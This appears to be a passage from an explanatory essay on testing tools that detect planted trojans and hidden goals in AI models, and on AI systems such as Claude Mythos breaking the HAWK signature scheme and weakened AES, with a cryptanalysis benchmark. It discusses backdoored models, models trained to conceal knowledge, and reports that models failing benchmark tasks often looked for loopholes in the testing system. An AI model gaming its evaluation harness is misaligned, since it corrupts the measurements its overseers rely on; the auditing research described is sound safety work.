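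Other evidence suggests that skill at finding planted flaws does carry over to unplanted ones. The TrojAI teams found "natural trojans" in models that nobody had tampered with. These models had learned false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. The shortcuts caused false alarms in the contest but were real weaknesses, and Reese and colleagues conclude that some of the programme's methods can help find and fix such flaws. One of Anthropic's auditing agents also found unplanted behaviour in Claude 4, including a "spiritual bliss" state that the company described when it released the model, though nobody knows what the agent missed.

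*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Qwen3, a family of open models whose developers had already trained them to conceal what they know about certain sensitive topics, so the study did not need to plant a flaw. Testers can look up the facts to check whether a technique gets the truth out of the model. The best techniques also worked on larger frontier open models. The concealment in these models is more realistic than a flaw made for a test, but the developers still put it there on purpose, whereas alignment researchers worry most about goals that emerge by accident.

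Casper and colleagues call their trojans a "basic sanity check", and that seems to describe the whole approach. There is little reason to expect a tool that misses planted flaws in otherwise normal models to find subtler ones, but passing the test doesn't show that a tool will find flaws that arise in other ways. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which of those models will most resemble future systems.

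### One claim in five parts

To set up even an unrealistic test, people have to decide what they are claiming. For example, a developer and a breaker who wanted to settle the earlier claim that "this test finds hidden goals" could write it out as follows. The limits on the auditor come from AuditBench, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | The audit correctly describes the hidden behaviour in at least 90% of models that have one, and reports one in at most 10% of clean models. |
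| Source of failure | A separate team plants a different behaviour in each of 20 models and gives 20 others harmless training. The team knows how the audit works. |
| Access | The auditor can chat with each model and inspect its internal activity, but has no training data and no copy of the original model. |
| Winning condition | The breaker wins if the audit misses at least five of the 20 planted behaviours, or reports a hidden behaviour in at least five of the 20 clean models. |
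| Effort allowed | The auditor may write 25,000 tokens and make up to ten guesses per model. The breaker has a month and a fixed computing budget. |

An audit that met the 90% standard exactly would miss five or more of the 20 behaviours only about 4% of the time, so a breaker who showed that many misses would have strong evidence that the audit falls short of the standard. The clean models prevent a worthless audit from passing by flagging every model. Without them, the definition would contain the students' first mistake in defining encryption.

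The access and effort entries can be exact, but the winning condition is less so because someone has to decide whether a guess matches the planted behaviour. One AuditBench model becomes increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Investigators saw reports of this and called it sycophancy. The judge counted that as a miss, but another judge might have accepted it. An auditor may also report a real fault that the original model already had. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove such faults and acknowledge that this complicates the rules for winning. A separate panel could settle disputes if both sides agreed in advance to accept its decisions.

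The source of failure is the hardest entry to fill in, because a developer who relies on the audit cares about behaviours that no one planted, and no one can sample from the population of models with hidden goals. If the audit survives, the developer has evidence about 20 planted behaviours and an argument that natural ones are similar. The two sides could limit disputes over that argument by agreeing beforehand on which training methods count as realistic. Wang and colleagues' checks for damage would be a reasonable start.

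### What the finders received

The contests paid modest sums. The contest page *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (CodaLab, 2023) lists rewards of $50,000 for the 2022 NeurIPS contest and $30,000 for the 2023 one. In 2022, first place paid $10,000 in the detection track and $5,000 for building trojans that fooled the detectors. The SaTML language-model contest paid its top three teams $4,000, $2,000 and $1,000, plus travel grants and computing time. Its $4,000 first prize would cover 32 hours of work at $125 an hour, a rate Schneier thought conservative in 1998.

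Authorship was probably worth more to academics. The organisers of the 2022 contest invited first-place teams to co-author the report, which appeared in conference proceedings. Straznickas and colleagues, who won one of the 2023 tracks, received a similar invitation and also published their own account online. Winners co-authored the report on the SaTML language-model contest, and entrants co-authored the one on the interpretability contest. Elsewhere, the Alignment Research Center has offered prizes for work on eliciting a model's hidden knowledge, and AI companies pay bounties for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety rules.

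These rewards attracted fewer people than the registration figures suggest. In 2022, 193 teams joined but only 70 made a submission. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), a report on a later contest run by the European Space Agency, counts at most 18 teams in the 2022 detection task and calls the turnout very limited. The SaTML contests drew 12 valid submissions and five entries. When so few people search, their failure to find a flaw proves little, as is also true of an unclaimed cipher prize.

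People who showed that the tests themselves were flawed received no prize, but other researchers used their work. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder's team as a reason for training the AuditBench models in several ways, and also in their list of the benchmark's limitations. Wang and colleagues adopted the team's method as one of their checks on whether a model with a planted flaw is realistic.

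## AI systems as codebreakers, 2025 and 2026

Few people searched for flaws in the contests that planted them, and public cryptography has long had the same shortage because few people can do cryptanalysis well. In 2026 AI systems began to do some of it. On 28 July Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had largely worked out. One led the designers of HAWK, a signature scheme in NIST's current contest, to withdraw it the next day. The other speeds up an attack on a weakened version of AES. Anyone with a large server can test the HAWK attack in a few hours, but two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves the AES attack was right.

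### A lattice in disguise

NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists HAWK among the schemes that advanced in May after 18 months of evaluation. HAWK was the only one of the nine based on lattices, and it offered small signatures and fast signing. According to Anthropic, it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

HAWK hides a simple lattice behind a complicated description. A toy version in two dimensions works like this:

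1. The signer's secret is a pair of vectors, (2, 1) and (5, 3). Adding and subtracting them reaches every point with whole-number coordinates, so they describe an ordinary square grid.
2. The public key contains three numbers. Two are the squared lengths of the vectors, 5 and 34. The third is 2 × 5 + 1 × 3 = 13, which fixes the angle between them.
3. The attacker looks for combinations of length 1. The second vector minus three times the first has a squared length of 34 − 6 × 13 + 9 × 5 = 1. Twice the second minus five times the first has a squared length of 4 × 34 − 20 × 13 + 25 × 5 = 1.
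4. These two combinations are the sides of a grid square. Using them as axes, the attacker can write the secret vectors as (−2, 1) and (−5, 3). This is a mirror image of the secret, with the same lengths and angle, so it works equally well as a key.

Two dimensions are easy to handle by hand. HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions proposed for use, has 1,024 dimensions, and the running time of known methods grows exponentially with that number.

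### The hidden symmetry

In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already shown that knowing a suitable symmetry of the lattice would halve the scheme's bits of security. A symmetry is a way of moving the lattice, a grid of points, onto itself without changing any distances. The points it leaves in place form a smaller lattice for the attacker to search. In the plane, for example, a mirror that swaps left and right leaves only the points on one line in place, so the attacker can search that line instead of the whole plane. HAWK's lattice has many symmetries, but nobody knew how to find a useful one from the public key, and van Gent and Pulles wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security.

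Mythos found a way through the number system that HAWK uses to keep its keys small. Its designers built the lattice from expressions such as 3 + 2z + 5z² + z³, where z is a number that gives −1 when raised to a certain power. Replacing z with −z flips the signs of the odd powers, which gives 3 − 2z + 5z² − z³, and doing so twice restores the original. The attack uses this sign flip as follows:

1. The attacker flips the signs in the public key. The result is the public key that would belong to a sign-flipped version of the secret.
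2. An unknown matrix connects the secret to its sign-flipped version. The attacker can write down equations for this matrix using only the two public keys. Their solutions form a lattice with half as many dimensions as the original, and the matrix is one of its shortest vectors.
3. The attacker searches this smaller lattice for its shortest vectors, which is the slow part.
4. The matrix provides a symmetry of the kind van Gent and Pulles needed, and their method then produces a working key.

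Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, prove that the hardest step for HAWK-512 involves finding shortest vectors in at most 257 dimensions. HAWK's designers had based their estimate on blocks of 452. The costs change as follows:

| Version | Earlier estimate | With the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (a challenge for attackers) | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | at most 2^108 |
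| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | at most 2^182 |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). It uses a different measure of computational work from the other two, and the paper's own starting figure is 2^62. The limits in the other rows are cautious. The attack would take about 2^81 work for HAWK-512 and 2^147 for HAWK-1024 by the designers' own estimation method, close to half the advertised number of bits.

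Straznickas and Weis recovered working signing keys for two HAWK-256 public keys. The Hacker News reports an expected time of three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. The attack program then signs a message with the recovered key and checks the signature with HAWK's official software. Nobody can run the attack on HAWK-512, and it does not work on Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising.

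### Sixty hours and $100,000

The person directing the HAWK work knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of Mythos read the published research, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One copy dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another worked out how to use it. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges for its models.

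HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme one day after the attack was published, but they had known about the attack since June, when Anthropic sent it to them. They explained in a notice on the HAWK website that obvious repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make the scheme uncompetitive with other lattice schemes.

How much credit the model deserves depends on how hard the last step was. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, as saying that three or four earlier attacks "came very close". Daniël van Gent thinks his own work with Ludo Pulles was missing only one modest step. NIST had also asked for more analysis of exactly this problem in HAWK's number system.

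Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026) posted another attack, in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*, two days after Anthropic's. For HAWK-512, it requires finding shortest vectors in up to 385 dimensions, compared with 513 for the previous analysis and 257 for Anthropic's attack. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), Hengyi Luo had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to find yet another attack, described in a preprint dated 17 July.

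Ducas argues that finding the right direction is harder than taking the final step, which seems fair. Still, van Gent and Pulles had published their result a year before Anthropic told the designers about the attack, and no expert had published the missing step in that time. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, thinks the lack of new mathematics is the most worrying part, because it suggests that AI systems can find more breaks just by applying known tools more thoroughly than people have.

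### Seven rounds of AES

Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, both known for breaking machine learning defences, ran the AES project. Their target was AES-128 with seven rounds instead of ten. The attack they wanted to improve dates from 2013 and takes about 2^99 steps:

1. The attacker first tabulates the patterns that the four middle rounds can produce from certain sets of 256 related messages.
2. The attacker obtains encryptions of chosen messages, then guesses nine bytes of key material in order to undo the outer rounds.
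3. A correct guess produces a pattern that is in the table. A wrong guess almost never does.

In 2010 Adi Shamir and two colleagues found a way to avoid guessing one byte in an earlier version of the attack. The byte affected only the order of the 256 values, so they ignored the order. Mythos found a way to avoid guessing another byte. This one distorts the values, but the lookup table in AES follows an algebraic formula, and the distortion leaves certain quantities unchanged.

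Ordinary numbers have a similar property. Take four numbers a, b, c and d, and calculate

(a − c)(b − d) / ((a − d)(b − c))

The answer is 8/5 for both 1, 2, 3 and 6 and their reciprocals, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Someone who compares only such quantities does not need to know whether anyone has inverted the numbers.

The attacker has one fewer byte to guess, which reduces the number of guesses by a factor of 256. At first, the new comparison was so slow that it cancelled this saving, but Mythos then found several shortcuts. Nasr and Carlini estimate in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* that the final attack takes between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 steps, which makes it 200 to 800 times faster.

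The attacker still needs 2^105 chosen messages. Callas (2026), in *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, remarks that this is "not going to happen in our space-time continuum". Because the attacker has to collect more messages than the computation has steps, a faster computation does little for the attack as a whole. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* cites a variant in the paper that balances the number of messages against the amount of computation and needs 2^96.3, an improvement of 2.7 bits on 2^99. Neither version of the attack threatens users of full AES.

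Again, people were working along the same lines. In *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) improved the same 2013 attack using the same feature of the lookup table. They submitted their preprint the day after Anthropic's release.

The main obstacle was Claude's pessimism. In early runs it gave up on AES, writing that there was "nothing easy to find" in a cipher so heavily studied, and it later proposed switching to a different one. The researcher replied with short messages telling it to stay with AES and look for something worth publishing. Claude had the main idea three days after it started on seven-round AES.

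### Why checking takes longer than finding

Nasr and Carlini could not run an attack with 2^89 steps, so they tested it in pieces. They proved that the new comparison never rejects the correct key and produced a computer-checked proof that it rejects wrong keys with high probability. They also ran the complete attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key. The attack is much slower than brute force at that size, but the run showed that its parts work together. Finally, they timed the two operations that account for most of the attack's computation. This work and writing the paper took several hundred hours, partly because neither was an expert in cryptography. They write that a paradigm in which people mainly verify a model's output "feels uncomfortable".

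Green argues that checking results is now the bottleneck for the whole field. In his experience, models are good at producing real results but better at producing misleading ones that look real. A complete attack like the one on HAWK is an exception, since anyone who doubts it can be given the code to run. A computer can check a formal proof of a theoretical speed-up, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

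People make plausible mistakes too, and AI systems can help catch them. In June 2026, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues described a far more serious attack on the scheme in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (2026). If four unproven assumptions held, the time needed to recover a key would grow only polynomially with key size, so larger keys would not make HAWK secure. They had not tested the assumptions and did not claim to have broken HAWK.

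Markku-Juhani Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University, implemented the attack with help from two AI models in 48 hours, using perhaps a few hundred prompts. *HAWK "Guessing Game" is not Polynomial-Time* (Saarinen, 2026) reports that the attack's key step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at a toy size of 8, where the real scheme uses 512 or 1,024. At size 16 it failed in all 51 trials. That second result means little by itself, because all 51 trials would fail about 70% of the time even if the success rate had not changed. The better evidence is that a quantity governing how many attempts the attack needs grew about 360-fold when the size doubled, while the fourth assumption required it to grow slowly. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged the finding.

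After the Anthropic release, Cong Ling, one of the four, wrote to NIST's mailing list that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis" (reproduced in Saarinen, *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, 2026). Ling concluded that people make mistakes and are slower than AI. He had lost to AI twice in a month, once when it helped refute his attack and once when it found a better one.

Cryptographers on the same list soon discussed how to judge such claims. Saarinen proposed that anyone publishing an AI-assisted attack supply a machine-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a smaller target. Daniel Apon asked for a shared standard for sorting AI-generated claims so that reviewers would not be overwhelmed. Either rule would shift some of the work of checking claims from readers to authors.

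### CryptanalysisBench

The HAWK and AES results are the two best that Anthropic had found, so they do not show how often AI systems succeed. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader measure, with 191 tasks that are mostly losing entries from four NIST contests. The first tier contains 49 schemes with known practical breaks. The second contains 142 schemes for which the team knew of no attack practical enough for the first tier, and the models attack these at full strength and in three weakened versions. A third group, the challenge set, uses versions of well-known ciphers at the limit of current attacks, including seven-round AES.

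The model gets the scheme's source code and must write a program that wins a security game, so no person has to judge the attack. A separate computer holds the keys and answers only the requests the game permits. In games like IND-CPA, where a blind guess wins half the time, the program must win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which would happen by luck about once in 1,000 tries.

| Model | Known practical breaks | Weakened (easy) | Weakened (hard) | Second tier at full strength |
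|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 35.7% | 16.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 17.1% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 22.1% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 14.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |

Between them, the models broke 14 second-tier schemes at full strength (last column), but only two of these breaks exploited flaws in the design. Ten exploited mistakes in the sample software, and two exploited gaps in the written specification. As far as the researchers know, both design flaws were new.

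The first attack is on SpoC, a scheme for encrypting and authenticating messages on small devices. One version of SpoC skips a scrambling step when it encrypts an empty message with no accompanying data. An attacker who requests that encryption and one other can work backwards to the full 128-bit key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found this attack independently, using the same two requests.

The second is in KINDI, a post-quantum encryption scheme. Most such schemes re-encrypt each message after decrypting it, to catch altered ciphertexts. KINDI's designers left this check out to save time and supplied a proof that it was unnecessary. The proof relied on the claim that only one ciphertext could lead to any given key. Mythos 5 found that slightly altered ciphertexts could lead to the same key, and used this to recover the secret key.

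No model reproduced the attack on SIKE, although the attack has been public since 2022. The models often identified the right attack but ran out of time turning it into a working program. When they could not break a full-strength scheme, most started looking for loopholes in the testing system. Opus 4.8 was more likely to build its own copy of the scheme, try a real attack and report that it had failed. Three of the researchers work at Anthropic, whose model ranked first, but the automatic scoring leaves little room for favouritism.

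AI agents have been less reliable at testing alignment claims, where no program can confirm a finding. In AuditBench, they often missed the planted behaviour even with the best tool, and another language model had to judge their answers.

### More software flaws than people can fix

AI systems found many software flaws before they found flaws in ciphers. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities in almost every program its researchers tried it on, including several major cryptographic libraries. It also reports that people now struggle to sort, confirm and repair all the flaws that language models find. Saarinen told a workshop in August 2026 that software patching was at an all-time high.

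Saarinen expects security to improve because AI "can't find bugs that aren't there", but that depends on repairs keeping up with discoveries. Rescorla doubted the value of finding flaws because nobody else might discover them, but AI models often seem to find the same ones. All five models in CryptanalysisBench solved the same 24 of the 49 first-tier tasks, and two of them broke SpoC in the same way. If attackers have models as good as the defenders', a flaw left unrepaired for six months is more dangerous than it used to be.

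Bounty programmes were designed when finding flaws was the scarce skill. Even then, companies had to sort through many worthless reports. Suppose a company receives 100 reports, each takes an hour to check, and five are valid. It spends 20 hours checking reports for every real flaw. If AI tools then quadruple the number of reports but only double the number of real flaws, the company spends 40 hours checking per flaw and has twice as many repairs to make. It could instead pay finders for a demonstration that a computer can rerun, as in CryptanalysisBench, or for a tested repair.

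### What survival is worth now

A scheme's record of surviving human attack is now weaker evidence that it is secure. The Technology Innovation Institute, in the United Arab Emirates, ran a contest in 2023 and 2024 with cash prizes for breaking reduced versions of McEliece, an encryption scheme based on error-correcting codes. The hardest challenge solved by the deadline was number 83. In 2026 Saarinen used a method that came out of his AI experiments to solve five harder ones. Three took between three and seven minutes on a laptop. He estimates that his solutions would have earned $50,000 two years earlier. The method works only for particular settings and does not break the standardised version, but it shows that the unclaimed prizes were weak evidence that those settings were secure.

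Less popular ciphers may be more vulnerable. LEA is an international standard for small devices. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview recovers the key with fewer than 2^30 messages in under an hour on a desktop computer, but has not published the details yet. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* argues that the greatest danger is to private and home-made ciphers that no expert had a reason to examine. An attacker might now be willing to pay $100,000 per result to break some of them.

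Surviving a serious AI attack could become better evidence than surviving human review, partly because testers can record how much effort went into it. Suppose a scheme has a 25% chance of being breakable, the failure rate among post-quantum entries that were still unbroken after the first round. If an AI system would find 86% of breaks, as Mythos 5 did in the first tier, and it finds nothing, the chance falls to

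(0.25 × 0.14) / (0.25 × 0.14 + 0.75) ≈ 4.5%

That is probably too optimistic, because the 86% applies to breaks that people had already found and published, and some of the models may have remembered them. If the system would find 30% of unknown breaks, the chance falls only to about 19%. Testers would also need to check that the model had really tried. If Anthropic's researcher had accepted Claude's first answer about AES, the result would have looked like evidence that no better attack existed. Such evidence also goes out of date quickly. According to Anthropic, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year before the HAWK attack.

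### Who gets the credit

Straznickas and Weis say that AI assisted with most of the mathematical discoveries in their paper, and that they mainly directed, organised and verified the work. They thank HAWK's designers for helping to attribute parts of the attack to earlier researchers, a task they say AI assistance makes harder. A model may combine ideas from many papers without recording which ones it used, whereas a person who borrows an idea usually remembers its source.

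*An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) says Nasr and Carlini deserve the credit for the AES attack because they chose the problem, built the system and spent nearly a month checking the result, while the model was their tool. Green leaves the question open. An applied cryptographer who reads his blog expects papers that combine known ideas in useful ways to lose much of their value once a model can write them in a few hours.

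If finding attacks becomes easy, cryptanalysis will have to reward the people who check them to get reliable results. There are early signs of this. Saarinen's refutation of the June attack gave him a paper and a conference talk, although it showed only that the attack had not broken HAWK. He predicts that conferences that already require authors to submit working code will also require machine-checkable proofs. But most checking still gets much less recognition. For example, HAWK's designers received a line in the acknowledgements for helping to verify the attack that ended their scheme's candidacy.
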